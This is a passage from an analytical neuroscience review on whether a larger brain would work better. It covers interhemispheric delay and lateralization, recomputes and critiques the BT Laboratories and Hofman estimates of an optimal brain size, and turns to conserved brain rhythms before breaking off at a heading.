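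The trend towards the right is weak evidence for the conjecture, because the conjecture doesn't predict which side an animal should favour. Individuals in larger-brained species seem more likely to favour the same side as each other, but no more likely to have a preference. Ocklenburg and colleagues suggest that social life may explain this, since animals that coordinate may benefit from sharing a bias.

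A stronger relationship could still exist for other tasks, because reaching for food may not need the fast, detailed exchange that the conjecture is about. The sample also over-represented primates and included some marsupials, which have no corpus callosum and connect their hemispheres by another route. *Imaging evolution of the primate brain* notes that nobody has yet comprehensively compared functional lateralization across primates.

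Bottlenose dolphins fit the prediction for large brains. They have asymmetric white matter, according to *Diffusion tractography reveals pervasive asymmetry of cerebral white matter tracts*, and *Behavioural laterality in foraging bottlenose dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)* reports a strong bias towards left turns when they feed at the seabed. But one species cannot establish a trend, and asymmetry is also common in small nervous systems. Ocklenburg and colleagues mention the worm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system is clearly asymmetric, and honeybees, which are lateralized, unlike the solitary mason bee. Long delays between the hemispheres therefore can't be necessary for specialization, although they might add to it in large brains.

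### How much the hemispheres need to exchange

People can respond quite quickly to a signal from the opposite hemisphere. *The optic chiasm* describes a method that Poffenberger introduced in 1912, in which a person sees a flash on one side and responds with either hand. Responses are usually only a few milliseconds slower when the signal has to cross between hemispheres. This delay is much shorter than the crossing time of a median axon, but the task needs only a simple signal, which the fastest axons can carry. The result is therefore weak evidence about the detailed exchanges that concerned Ringo and his co-authors.

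Behavioural estimates are also hard to obtain for other tasks. An earlier review had concluded that only experiments on simple hand reactions gave consistent results. Brysbaert (1994), in *Behavioral estimates of interhemispheric transmission time and the signal detection method*, noticed that these were also the only experiments that consistently used many people and many observations.

Cipollini and Cottrell cite evidence that people with a larger callosum tend to be less lateralized, and that the extra size comes from additional thin axons rather than thicker ones. They think the conjecture predicts the opposite. However, the conjecture depends on limited capacity as well as delay, and more axons can carry a more detailed signal even if each is slow. Cipollini and Cottrell also cite strong correlations between activity in matching areas of the two hemispheres. These correlations were largely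 measured with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen over seconds, so they can't reveal a delay of 30 milliseconds.

Recordings of neurons provide better evidence. *Cognitive independence and interactions between cerebral hemispheres* (Brincat and Miller, 2025) describes monkeys that had to decide whether a picture matched an earlier one. At first, the prefrontal cortex in each hemisphere mainly distinguished pictures on the opposite side of view. After a few hundred milliseconds, both hemispheres represented whether the picture was a match. A single crossing of the corpus callosum accounts for only a small part of that time.

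Brincat and Miller also describe how the hemispheres pass a moving object between them. As the object crosses the middle of the visual field, the receiving hemisphere appears to prepare for it before the sending one stops tracking it. Such prediction can hide a fixed delay. For memory and attention in space, by contrast, the hemispheres work fairly separately. People remember more items when the items are split between left and right than when all are on one side. In monkeys, fluctuations in spatial attention were uncorrelated between the two hemispheres' visual areas. Monkeys have much smaller brains than people, so this separation does not require a very large brain. It also divides space between hemispheres that do similar work, unlike the division between speech and other skills.

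### Specialization as a way round the delay

Even if delay is only one cause of specialization among several, specialization can reduce its effect. Suppose a task needs six exchanges between two groups of neurons. If the groups are in different hemispheres, median callosal axons would add about 190 milliseconds. If they are 1 cm apart in the same hemisphere, linked by axons at Ruthig and colleagues' median speed for short fibres, the six exchanges take about 22 milliseconds. One crossing to bring in information from the other hemisphere raises the total to about 54 milliseconds.

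Much of the reduction in delay from keeping processing within one hemisphere comes from the shorter distance, but some links within a hemisphere are long too. The same reasoning therefore favours compact groups of related areas throughout the brain, with the midline as only one of the boundaries between them.

Specialization also has drawbacks. If only one hemisphere can do a task, damage there is harder to make up for, and information from the other hemisphere always arrives late because it has to cross between them. Tasks that need repeated, detailed exchange across the whole brain gain nothing from specialization. But where both hemispheres would otherwise hold copies of the same circuit, keeping only one frees space for something else, so a larger brain can add abilities even as its hemispheres become slower to work together.

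## The BT Laboratories estimate of an optimal brain

In *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick estimated the best size for a brain by assuming that every response has to involve the whole brain, which is when delays across it matter most. They concluded that the human brain performs 20 to 30% below the optimum, and that the optimal brain would have about twice the volume of the human brain.

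### An unreviewed paper

All three worked at BT Laboratories, the research arm of the British telephone company. In *The ultimate PC*, Connor (1995) describes Cochrane as head of the laboratories and one of Britain's leading technology "futurologists".

The paper survives on Cochrane's website, which names no journal. Hofman cites it only by its web address and dates it to 1995. The surviving text is probably a little later, because it mentions Kasparov's difficulties against Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer he first played in 1996. *New Scientist*, a popular magazine, reported the work in January 1997, and Arthur (1997) described it in a newspaper article, *The limits of intelligence*, as "published in New Scientist". There is no sign of a journal version or peer review. The formulas are simple enough to check by hand, and several of the printed results don't follow from them.

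### The response-time model

Cochrane and colleagues define an intelligent system as one that compares its present situation with its memories. A system is more intelligent if it can compare more memories or compare them faster. They treat each synapse as one unit of memory and require every incoming signal to be able to reach every synapse. Capacity is then roughly the amount of memory reached per unit of time.

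The time has two parts. The first is spent at synapses. If there are M synapses and each element connects to I others, the path-length formula gives the number of steps:

P = log M / log I.

Each step takes 2 milliseconds. The second part is the time a signal takes to cross the brain at 10 m/s. The brain's volume grows in proportion to the number of paths, which is I × M / 2, so its diameter grows as the cube root of that number. Adding connections reduces the number of steps but widens the brain, so signals take longer to cross it.

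Cochrane and colleagues work through three cases, each with 10^15 synapses:

- A normal brain has an interconnectivity, I, of 10,000. It needs four steps, is 10 cm across and responds in 20 milliseconds.
- A "binary" brain has an interconnectivity of 2. It is only 1.25 cm across, but it needs 50 steps and takes 101 milliseconds.
- A fully connected brain needs one step, but it is 100 metres across and takes 10 seconds.

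Researchers at BT Laboratories conclude that real brains have about 10,000 connections per element because this number is the best compromise between synapse time and travel time, not because any algorithm requires it.

The figures in the next table are calculated from their stated rules, with the normal brain's diameter fixed at 10 cm, except for the last column, which gives their own totals.

| Interconnectivity | Synapse time (ms) | Diameter | Travel time (ms) | Total (ms) | Printed total (ms) |
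|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (binary) | 99.7 | 0.6 cm | 0.6 | 100 | 101 |
| 100 | 15 | 2.2 cm | 2.2 | 17.2 | |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.6 cm | 4.6 | 14.6 | |
| 10,000 (normal) | 7.5 | 10 cm | 10 | 17.5 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 6 | 22 cm | 22 | 27.5 | |
| 10^15 (full) | 2 | 460 m | 46,000 | 46,000 | 10,000 |

The cube-root rule gives diameters of about 0.6 cm and 460 metres for the two extreme brains, not the printed 1.25 cm and 100 metres. The fully connected brain would take 46 seconds to respond, not 10. Both extremes are still far slower than the normal brain, so these errors don't affect the qualitative point.

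The claim that 10,000 connections is the ideal number is weaker. The total time is lowest near 1,000 connections, and anything from 100 to 10,000 comes within 3 milliseconds of the minimum. Because this hundredfold range is all nearly optimal, it isn't very informative that the real brain lies at one end of it. Cochrane and colleagues looked for the point where synapse time equals travel time, but that isn't where their sum is smallest. The two are equal at about 5,000 connections, where the total is 16 milliseconds.

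The fastest brain in the table, with 1,000 connections per element, has a tenth of the normal brain's volume but the same number of synapses. On its own, this part of the model favours shrinking the brain rather than doubling it.

The result also depends on the assumed axon speed. Ruthig and colleagues' median speed for human callosal axons is 3.4 m/s, about a third of the model's 10 m/s. At that speed, the normal brain would take 37 milliseconds, and the minimum would be 21 milliseconds at about 180 connections. Real neurons, with thousands of synapses each, would be far from the optimum.

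The path count is also a problem. With 10^15 synapses and 10,000 connections each, the formula gives 5 × 10^18 paths. In a sphere 10 cm across, each path would have about a ten-thousandth of a cubic micrometre. Cochrane and colleagues say that the paths are larger than the synapses, but Wen and Chklovskii put the volume of a synapse at a fraction of a cubic micrometre, which is thousands of times the space available to each path. The paths can fit only if very many of them share each axon.

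The cube-root rule for changes in interconnectivity is defensible even when connections share axons, although the literal number of paths is not. In Murre and Sturdy's shared-axon model, volume is also proportional to the fraction of neurons that each neuron reaches, if the number of neurons is fixed.

### Thicker axons and more blood vessels

Cochrane and colleagues also considered a brain that uses extra volume to speed up its axons. Doubling an axon's diameter doubles its signal speed but quadruples its volume. If the whole brain grows to four times its volume, its diameter becomes 1.59 times as large. Signals traveling twice as fast then cross it in 79% of the original time, a speed gain of about 26%. They round this to 25% and present it as the entire gain in intelligence from quadrupling the brain's size.

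That figure assumes that signal speed in myelinated axons is proportional to their diameter. Elsewhere, the paper assumes that speed rises with the square root of diameter. Doubling the diameter would then raise speed only 1.41-fold, and signals would take 12% longer to cross the enlarged brain.

Two other simplifications affect the estimate in opposite ways. The calculation leaves out the extra axon length in an enlarged brain. Wen and Chklovskii showed that in a brain made only of long axons, this extra length would cancel the entire gain. But the paper also assumes that myelinated fibres fill about 90% of the brain, while Hofman puts white matter at about 35%. At 35%, doubling the thickness of all the long axons would make the brain 2.6 times as large, and signals would cross it 46% faster, even with the extra length included. This calculation treats white matter as nothing but axons,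 but it suggests that 25% is not a firm limit.

Blood vessels reduce the gain. Cochrane and colleagues imagine joining eight brains into one with twice the radius. The combined brain needs an additional artery and vein to carry blood to and from its centre. These have eight times the cross-section of the largest vessels in each original brain and twice the length, so they take up 16 times the volume in a brain only eight times as large. Cochrane and colleagues add up the vessels at every level and find that the share of the brain filled by blood vessels roughly doubles each time the radius doubles.

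The space taken up by blood vessels is, on its own, a remote limit. The BT Laboratories team estimates that blood fills about a fourteenth of a human brain, so the radius could double three times before vessels took up half the space. In the same branching model, a larger brain would need little extra blood pressure. The team also concludes that heat would not limit brain size until the diameter was at least ten times its present value, even though they assume that the brain produces 50 watts, compared with Hofman's figure of about 15 watts.

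Blood vessels become a much tighter limit in the paper's discussion of signal speed, where the share of the brain filled by blood doubles each time the brain's *volume* doubles, rising from 7% to 14% with the first doubling. The gain from faster axons falls to 15% at both two and four times the present volume. At eight times, performance drops 12% below that of today's brain, the paper's only numerical example of negative returns.

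The calculation behind the 12% isn't printed, but it can be reconstructed. If blood's share of brain volume doubles with each doubling of that volume, blood fills 56% of a brain eight times as large and leaves 44% for everything else. If the gain before counting vessels is the cube root of eight, or 2, the result is 2 × 0.44 = 0.88, exactly a 12% fall.

The negative return, however, appears to come from confusing volume with radius. By the paper's own derivation, an eightfold increase in volume doubles the radius once, so blood should fill only 14% of the brain. The same calculation then gives 2 × 0.86 = 1.72, a gain of 72%. The more cautious rule behind the 25% figure would give a gain of 41% before accounting for blood vessels and about 22% after. With Hofman's lower estimate of the blood share, about 4%, the fall would become a gain even if the share did double with each doubling of volume.

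### Adding synapses instead

Thicker axons are a strange use for all of a brain's extra volume, because they add no memory. A growing brain could add synapses instead. Suppose that interconnectivity and axon speed stay the same, and that travel takes up nearly all of the response time. The time then grows in proportion to the brain's diameter, as the cube root of M. Under the paper's own definition of intelligence,

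capacity ≈ M / time, which grows as M / M^(1/3) = M^(2/3).

With eight times as many synapses, signals take twice as long to travel and capacity quadruples. At that size, each further synapse adds half as much capacity as it did at the original size. Returns diminish as the brain grows but never become negative.

Travel time doesn't quite dominate in a brain of human size, so the result is slightly more favourable. Doubling the number of synapses raises the total time from 17.5 to 20.3 milliseconds, because the number of steps barely changes. Capacity rises by 73%, compared with 59% under the pure power law. In the paper, a fourfold increase in volume gives only a 25% gain, because all of the extra volume goes to thicker axons. If the extra volume held more synapses instead, the power law would give a gain of about 150%.

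More generally, this measure of capacity falls only if response time grows faster than the number of elements reached. The table uses the same calculation for delays from several wiring models, counting neurons reached if a model doesn't count synapses separately. The calculations omit synapse time and hold axon speed constant, except in Wen and Chklovskii's model, where axon speed cancels out.

| Wiring | Delay grows as | Elements reached per unit time grow as | Effect of 8 times the elements |
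|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interconnectivity (Cochrane and colleagues) | N^(1/3) | N^(2/3) | 4 |
| One long axon per neuron (Wen and Chklovskii) | N^(1/2) | N^(1/2) | 2.8 |
| Shared axons to a fixed fraction of neurons (Murre and Sturdy) | N^(5/6) | N^(1/6) | 1.4 |
| A separate fibre for every pair (Braitenberg) | N | constant | 1 |

Even a separate fibre between every pair of neurons, the most wasteful wiring in the table, only brings the gain down to zero.

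Capacity does eventually peak, because blood vessels compete with synapses for space. If the vessels' share of that space doubles with each doubling of the brain's radius, capacity peaks at about nine times the present diameter, or 800 times the present volume. If their share doubles with each doubling of volume, capacity peaks at 5.6 times the present volume, at about twice its present level. Neither peak is close to the paper's optimum.

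Under the M^(2/3) rule, a tenfold gain in capacity would still require 32 times as many synapses and a brain of about 44 litres. Cochrane and colleagues doubted that genetic engineering could achieve a tenfold gain, and nothing in the recomputed model suggests that enlarging the brain would be a practical way to do it.

### Where the peak comes from

The paper estimates the optimum from a plot of processing capability against interconnectivity, which ranges from 2 to 100,000, and axon speed, which ranges from 1 to 400 m/s. The number of synapses is not a variable, so the larger brains in the plot seem to have more or thicker wiring for the same amount of memory. If so, the plot doesn't show whether a brain with more memory would work better.

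The paper doesn't give the formula for its plot, so the peak cannot be checked directly, but the stated rules allow a rough reconstruction. If the brain kept its present volume and 10^15 synapses but had 1,000 connections per element instead of 10,000, the freed space would allow axons 3.2 times as thick, which would carry signals 3.2 times as fast. The response time would fall from 17.5 to 13.2 milliseconds. The present brain would be 25% below this alternative, within the paper's range of 20 to 30%. The match may be a coincidence, but the entire improvement here comes from rewiring at the same size. If the brain also doubled in volume, with still thicker axons, the time would fall only to 12.8 milliseconds.

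Cochrane and colleagues describe the peak as a broad plateau. They present this as a strength, because errors in the inputs would hardly change the conclusion that enlarging the brain would improve performance little. But a plateau also makes the position of the optimum uncertain, because when performance barely changes with size, small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the best size.

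The paper is inconsistent about that position. One passage puts the optimal diameter at about 10 cm, which is also its figure for the existing brain, but the summary gives a maximum effective diameter of 10 to 20 cm. Doubling the volume of a 10 cm brain would make it 12.6 cm across, which is within that range. A sphere 10 cm across holds only about half a litre, and twice that is just over a litre, still less than the 1.4 litres of a real human brain.

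Cochrane and colleagues argue for a diameter of 10 cm on the grounds that a signal should cross the brain within the width of one nerve pulse, which they compare to a computer's clock cycle. They estimate that neurons carry about 100 bits per second, which implies a pulse about 10 milliseconds wide. Wen and Chklovskii put the duration of a pulse at around a millisecond, which would reduce the diameter to 1 cm at a signal speed of 10 m/s. It is also unclear why a computation should have to finish within one pulse, especially since Cochrane and colleagues say the brain has no common clock.

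The paper places the brain 20 to 30% below the optimum, but later concludes that it is within 10 to 20% of its "absolute maximum". Under the first estimate, the best brain would outperform the present one by 25 to 43%, and under the second by 11 to 25%. The press used the smaller figures. Arthur reported that people could improve their processing ability by 20% at most, and Reuters' *Brain Not Evolving Any Time Soon* (1997) put the brain within 20% of its capacity. Neither story mentioned that the estimate came from a plot with a broad plateau, or that the paper gave two different margins.

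### Does every response search the whole brain?

The model's most important premise is that a signal should be compared with all the related information in the brain. Cochrane and colleagues call anything less "partial processing". According to Reuters, Robert Barton, a biological anthropologist at the University of Durham, objected at the time that processing information does not necessarily involve the whole brain, and that new or more specialised structures could still increase intelligence.

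His objection greatly affects the scaling. If a task uses one region of fixed size, its response time doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the brain. Adding more of these regions would increase total memory without slowing any of them down, although tasks that combine several distant regions would still become slower. Capacity for local tasks could grow in proportion to the number of regions if they can work at the same time.

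Even when a signal has to reach the whole brain, dividing memory by response time assumes that one search must finish before the next begins. The model's neurons can send a pulse every 10 milliseconds, while a response takes 20, so a second search could start when the first was half finished. If the searches don't interfere, the number completed per second depends on how often they start, and a longer delay makes answers arrive later but not less often. Overlapping searches don't help an animal that needs one answer quickly, or a computation in which each step depends on the one before.

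Travel time across the brain may be only a small part of the time a single urgent response takes. Cochrane and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100 milliseconds to see a threat, recognise it, decide what to do and send a command to the muscles. They attribute much of this time to averaging the signals of many unreliable neurons. If the 100 milliseconds include the 20-millisecond search, making the search 25% shorter would save 5 milliseconds, or 5% of the total.

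More recent estimates of human performance also suggest that the bottleneck lies elsewhere. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that a person's overall information throughput is about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about a billion. Cochrane and colleagues' estimate for the senses was roughly a tenth of that, but either figure far exceeds the rate for behaviour. A brain that could search all its memory every 20 milliseconds would complete 50 searches per second, or five for each bit of behaviour. Faster searches would not necessarily make a person respond faster or think better.

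## Hofman's estimate of the largest useful primate brain

Michel Hofman, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, also puts the best brain size at two to three times the human one, but he argues from anatomy instead of response times. As primate brains grow, the cortex takes up a larger share of the brain, mainly because of its white matter. Hofman extended this trend to brains larger than any primate's and looked for the size at which the cortex begins to crowd out the rest of the brain. He concludes that processing capacity peaks at a brain size of about 3,500 cubic centimetres and that a brain built on the primate plan could not exceed about 8,750.

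Hofman set out the argument in *Brain evolution in hominids* (2001) and returned to it in reviews published in 2012, 2014 and 2015. In both the 2001 and 2015 chapters, he claims that humans have "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", which is odd if the best brain is two and a half times as large as ours. In the 2014 review, he sets aside blood supply and the difficulty of childbirth as the main obstacles to a larger brain, which leaves the brain's internal layout.

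### What the cortex leaves over

Hofman fitted one power law to gray matter and another to white matter across the anthropoid primates (monkeys, apes and humans). Gray matter grows as brain volume to the power 0.985, and white matter to the power 1.241. When brain volume doubles, gray matter grows 1.98-fold and white matter 2.36-fold. Subtracting both from total brain volume gives the predicted volume of the rest of the brain, which Hofman calls subcortical and which includes the cerebellum and brain stem.

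The 2014 review prints the exponents without the multipliers that go with them. The multipliers here are a reconstruction, with all volumes in cubic centimetres:

- white matter ≈ 0.071 × V^1.241
- gray matter ≈ 0.42 × V^0.985

| Brain volume | White matter | Gray matter | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (a monkey) | 22 | 39 | 39 |
| 1,400 (a human) | 570 | 527 | 303 |
| 3,600 | 1,839 | 1,337 | 424 |
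| 5,000 | 2,765 | 1,848 | 387 |
| 7,000 | 4,198 | 2,574 | 228 |
| 8,790 | 5,570 | 3,220 | 0 |

The reconstructed peak is at about 3,600 cubic centimetres and the ceiling at about 8,800, close to Hofman's 3,575 and 8,750. The white-matter curve also matches his predictions that white matter would fill 1,470 cubic centimetres of a 3,000 cubic centimetre brain and 65% of a 10,000 cubic centimetre brain.

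Two other figures differ from Hofman's. Subcortical volume reaches 424 cubic centimetres at the peak, compared with his 366, and white matter fills 41% of a human brain, compared with his 35%. Multipliers of 0.063 and 0.503 largely fix both mismatches and barely change the peak and ceiling. But with them, the 3,000-cubic-centimetre brain has only 1,300 cubic centimetres of white matter, so Hofman's published figures seem to come from more than one fit.

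The ceiling follows from the peak. Because gray matter's share hardly changes with size, the ceiling is always close to 1.241^(1/0.241), or 2.45, times the volume at the peak.

### How far the peak can move

Hofman gives the white-matter exponent as 1.241 ± 0.020, where 0.020 is probably the standard error. Raising or lowering the exponent by one standard error moves the peak to about 2,800 or 4,900 cubic centimetres, if the curve still passes through the same point at 300 cubic centimetres, which is within the range of living primates. With two standard errors, a common margin for such estimates, the peak moves to 2,200 or 7,200. If the curves meet at 100 cubic centimetres instead, one standard error moves it to 2,500 or 5,400.

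Changing the gray-matter share has a similar effect. Hofman's rounded shares for the human brain, 50% gray matter and 35% white, add up to 85%, but he gives 80% for the whole cortex. With his exponents unchanged, those two shares put the peak at 2,800 cubic centimetres. Lowering gray matter to 45%, which brings the cortex to 80%, moves the peak to 4,100.

Other researchers usually compare white matter with gray matter, not with the whole brain. Hofman's two exponents together imply that white matter grows as the 1.26 power of gray matter. The next table changes only this exponent, keeping his gray-matter curve and the white-matter volume at 300 cubic centimetres.

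| Source of the exponent | White against gray matter | Peak | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical value of 4/3 | 1.33 | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Hofman, mammals with folded brains | 1.30 | 2,200 | 5,400 |
| Hofman, anthropoid primates | 1.26 | 3,600 | 8,800 |
| Zhang and Sejnowski, mammals | 1.23 | 5,800 | 14,300 |
| Smaers and colleagues, anthropoid primates | 1.18 | 19,700 | 49,500 |

The exponents differ by only 0.15, but the peaks range from just above human size to nearly 20 litres.

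The theoretical value of 4/3 comes from Zhang and Sejnowski, who assumed that the brain's layout keeps long axons as short as possible. Their formula also divides by cortical thickness. If thickness grows as about the 0.1 power of gray matter volume, the predicted exponent falls to the 1.23 that they measured. De Lussanet objects that the derivation is circular, because it assumes a relationship between gray matter and axon length and then in effect derives the same relationship. If he is right, 1.23 describes existing brains, but the derivation gives no theoretical reason to expect the same exponent in larger ones.

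Smaers and colleagues (2010) report the lowest value in *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement*. They compared 18 anthropoid species and allowed for shared ancestry, since closely related species aren't fully independent observations. Their 95% confidence interval, 1.06 to 1.30, includes Hofman's 1.26 but is too wide to locate the peak. A value of 1.30 puts the peak at about 2,300 cubic centimetres, and 1.06 puts it at a brain size so large that the model sets no practical limit.

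A single exponent may not apply to all mammals. Mota and colleagues concluded in *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* (2019) that white matter does not follow a universal law across mammalian groups. In *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* (2010), Bassett and colleagues derived the exponent from how the wiring is organised and allowed it to vary between kinds of brain and groups of animals.

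Cell counts support the same conclusion. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel compared rodents and primates in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* (2013). Total cortical volume, gray and white matter together, grew as the 1.65 power of the number of cortical neurons in rodents but as the 0.97 power in primates. Earlier counts from more primate species had given 1.09. Hofman's curves imply a power of about 1.14 between human size and the peak, if gray matter per neuron stays constant. This is near the top of the 2013 study's confidence interval for primates, 0.78 to 1.16. At the central estimate, white matter would not crowd out the rest of the brain the way Hofman expects.

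### The same brains without a peak

Hofman's curve has a peak partly because he treats the size of each part of the cortex as a power of brain size. If that power law held at every size, any part that grows faster than the whole brain would eventually become larger than it. In the reconstruction, white matter would outgrow the entire brain at about 58 litres. Real brains must depart from the power law before they reach that size, but the law doesn't show where.

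Smaers and colleagues instead compared the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex, with the rest of the brain. They found that the neocortex grows as the 1.09 power of the rest, with a confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.21. The interval includes 1, so the data are consistent with the neocortex keeping a constant share of the brain. Even with an exponent of 1.21, the rest of the brain would keep growing as the neocortex grew.

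The two methods give very different predictions for a large brain. If a human brain that is 80% cortex grew to 3,575 cubic centimetres, its subcortical structures would occupy about 670 cubic centimetres according to the 1.09 power. Hofman's figure is 366. Both methods describe living primates reasonably well, but whether there is a peak at all depends on which one is used.

De Lussanet fits white matter with a curve in which its share of the cerebrum approaches one half but never exceeds it. On Zhang and Sejnowski's data, this curve accounts for 99.5% of the variation in white matter, compared with 99.6% for their power law. White matter would rise only from about 40% of a human-sized cerebrum to 43% of one 2.5 times that size. De Lussanet's curve doesn't cover subcortical volume, so it doesn't replace Hofman's estimate, but it lacks the runaway growth in white matter that produces that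 estimate.

Hofman's peak lies at about 2.5 times human brain size and his ceiling at about six times, but no living primate has a brain larger than a human's, so neither figure can be checked directly. The upper end of the primate trend depends heavily on humans alone, since a chimpanzee's brain weighs only about 420 grams. If white matter makes up 35% of the human brain, humans fall below the white-matter curve that Hofman uses for his predictions. *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* (2024) tested the scaling laws on scans of a much wider range of mammals, but included no brain larger than 1,597 cubic centimetres. Some whales and elephants have brains larger than Hofman's optimum, but his curves describe only primates.

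### Leftover volume and processing power

The volume left for subcortical structures peaks when the brain reaches 3,575 cubic centimetres. Hofman sets this largest subcortical volume to 100% and places modern humans at about two-thirds of it. He describes the result as an upper limit to the brain's processing power, though he neither measures nor calculates processing power.

To connect the two, Hofman suggests that primates with very large brains might have "a declining capability for neuronal integration" despite having more cortical neurons. This makes some sense, because the cerebellum works closely with the cortex, and he cites evidence that the two gain neurons together as brains grow. A cortex that outgrew the structures it works with might use its extra neurons poorly.

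But if that is the problem, the subcortical share should matter more than the absolute volume, and the share has no turning point at 3,575. In the reconstruction, it falls from 39% of a monkey's brain to 22% of a human's and 12% at the peak. Much of this decline occurred as primate brains grew to human size, and it does not imply that a monkey's brain has more processing power than a human's.

Absolute volume gives strange results too. By this measure, a brain of 7,000 cubic centimetres would be weaker than one of 1,000 because it would have slightly less subcortical tissue, even though it would have almost seven times as much gray matter. Subcortical structures also would not be short of space just past the peak, since the volume left for them would not fall below today's human level until the brain reached about 6,200 cubic centimetres.

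If capacity depends on gray matter instead, returns barely diminish. Each added cubic centimetre of brain contains about 0.37 cubic centimetres of gray matter, both at human size and at the supposed optimum. Between those sizes, white matter's share of each addition rises from 50% to 63%, and subcortical tissue's share falls by the same amount.

Hofman's more direct argument about processing concerns conduction delay. He writes that once most of a brain consists of connections, further growth is unproductive, because longer conduction times slow the units enough to cancel the benefit of adding more. In the reconstruction, white matter passes half of the brain's volume at about 3,300 cubic centimetres, not far from the peak. But nothing special happens to delay at one half, and the review includes no calculation showing that the gain and the loss cancel there. Wen and Chklovskii's square-root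 rule for delay doesn't produce such a cancellation either.

### Folding and the gyral window

A second geometric argument, about the folds of the cortex, puts the limit at 2,800 cubic centimetres. The folds also affect how much wiring a large brain needs.

Once a brain exceeds 3 or 4 cubic centimetres, its cortex grows almost entirely by spreading out, not by getting thicker. To explain the limited thickness, Wen and Chklovskii use the thickness of the wires and the number of connections to predict that delays are shortest when gray matter is about 1 mm thick, which is roughly the thickness of real cortex. Because the cortex spreads faster than the brain's outer surface, it has to fold. Hofman calculates that a mouse brain enlarged to human size without any change of shape would have about 480 square centimetres of cortex, compared with about 2,000 in a human brain.

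The trend also holds within primates. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity in the Human and Nonhuman Primate* (2021) reports that cortical surface grew as the 0.85 power of cerebral volume across 14 species. A cerebrum with ten times the volume therefore has about 7.1 times the surface, compared with 4.6 times if its shape stayed the same.

Folding can shorten connections, because fibres can cut through the white matter between folds instead of following the surface. Hofman argues that folding makes large brains more compact and faster than they would otherwise be. In one theory, the fibres cause the folding by pulling connected regions together. In *How the Cortex Gets Its Folds*, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2012) built a model in which tension in fibre bundles determines how far the surface folds inward.

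A 2015 study in *Science*, whose abstract Medical Xpress (2015) reprinted, later found that the degree of folding depends on the area of the cortex and the square root of its thickness. This holds within one cortex, between individuals and across species, and the underlying model also accounts for crumpled balls of paper. The cortex may therefore fold because of simple mechanics, whether or not this produces the best wiring. De Lussanet points out that folds also lengthen some routes, because fibres between two places on facing sides of a groove have to go around the bottom, even if the places almost touch. He suggests that birds may avoid this problem because their cerebrum consists of clusters of cells instead of a folded sheet.

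Prothero and Sundsten proposed in 1984 that folding has a limit. Each ridge of the cortex, or gyrus, exchanges signals with the rest of the brain through its base, where it joins the white matter underneath. They called the plane across this base the gyral "window". More folds make the ridges and their windows narrower. According to Hofman's summary, the total area of the windows increases with brain size up to 2,800 cubic centimetres and then shrinks, even though the cortex keeps growing. Beyond that point, more cortex has to communicate through less space, so its regions become less integrated and responses slow down.

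Unlike the argument from leftover subcortical volume, this one directly concerns communication, but its model of the brain's shape is unrealistic. Prothero and Sundsten represent the cerebrum as a cube of white matter covered with identical ridges, separated by grooves of equal depth. De Lussanet notes that in a large brain of this shape, the ridges would have no room for white matter. Neighbouring grooves in real brains differ greatly in depth, and he thinks the supposed limit is unlikely to be a real design problem.

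Three calculations, including the BT Laboratories estimate of about twice the present volume, place the best brain size at two to three times that of humans. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because one concerns response speed, another the area through which folds communicate, and the third the space outside the cortex. Hofman's figure could also have been 2,200 or 7,200 within its own margin of error.

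### A limit for one body plan

Hofman's extrapolation assumes that larger primate brains would keep following past trends, within what he calls the existing "Bauplan", or body plan. He accepts that new structures or more specialised areas could evolve. He also says brains would never approach the 8,750 ceiling without a radical change in organisation, because a brain at that ceiling would have no room for anything but cortex.

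At least one of Hofman's scaling trends seems to have to change before the brain reaches its supposed optimum of 3,575 cubic centimetres. Hofman reports that the cerebellum takes up a steady 10 to 15% of brain mass across different orders of mammals. In a brain of that size, it would occupy roughly 360 to 540 cubic centimetres, but his curve leaves only 366 for all subcortical structures together. The cerebellum would therefore leave almost no room for the brain stem and other structures, or would exceed the available space by itself.

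Larger brains could also be wired differently. By Hofman's figures, the human cerebrum has six times as many myelinated axons as a rhesus monkey's but only three times as many cortical processing units, so each unit has about twice as many long axons. His model extends this trend to larger brains. But one of his graphs also shows an alternative for very large brains, in which the number of units keeps growing without a matching increase in connections, and more of the wiring becomes local.

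That path would not require a drastic loss of connections. Suppose a primate brain grew from 1,400 to 3,575 cubic centimetres while white and gray matter kept their present shares of its volume. Subcortical structures would also keep their share, so their volume would not peak. The brain would be 1.37 times as wide, and its long axons would be about 1.37 times as long. If those axons stayed the same thickness, each unit of gray matter would have about 27% fewer of them, and signals would take 37% longer to cross the brain.

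## Brain rhythms that keep their timing across mammals

Most brain rhythms run at nearly the same frequency across mammals, even though signals may take longer to cross a larger brain. In *Scaling Brain Size, Keeping Timing*, Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer (2013) point out that this holds across a 17,000-fold range in brain volume, or about a 26-fold range in width. They argue that timing has priority in brain evolution, and that wiring, axon thickness and the layout of regions have had to change to preserve it. On this view, the main drawback of a larger brain is the extra wiring it needs rather than a loss of speed.

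### What a rhythm does

A brain rhythm is a repeated rise and fall in the activity of many neurons at once, which electrodes pick up as a wave in voltage. In the cortex, the rhythm depends largely on inhibitory neurons, which fire together and briefly silence the cells around them. Those cells can fire again once the inhibition wears off. Neurons therefore respond readily to input during one part of each cycle and poorly during another.

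Timing matters because the effect of an input on a neuron soon fades. Two weak signals may make the neuron fire if they arrive almost together, but not if they are far apart. Learning has a time window too. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse typically strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. A long delay could reverse that order and weaken a useful connection. According to Buzsáki and colleagues, these windows depend on membranes and molecules that vary little between mammals, so they are about the same length in large and small brains.

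Rhythms also interact, usually with a slower one controlling the strength of a faster one. In *Brain Rhythms Form the Brain's Internal Language*, an article for children, Buzsáki (2026) compares the fastest rhythms to letters, which slower rhythms group into words and sentences.

### Frequencies from mouse to human

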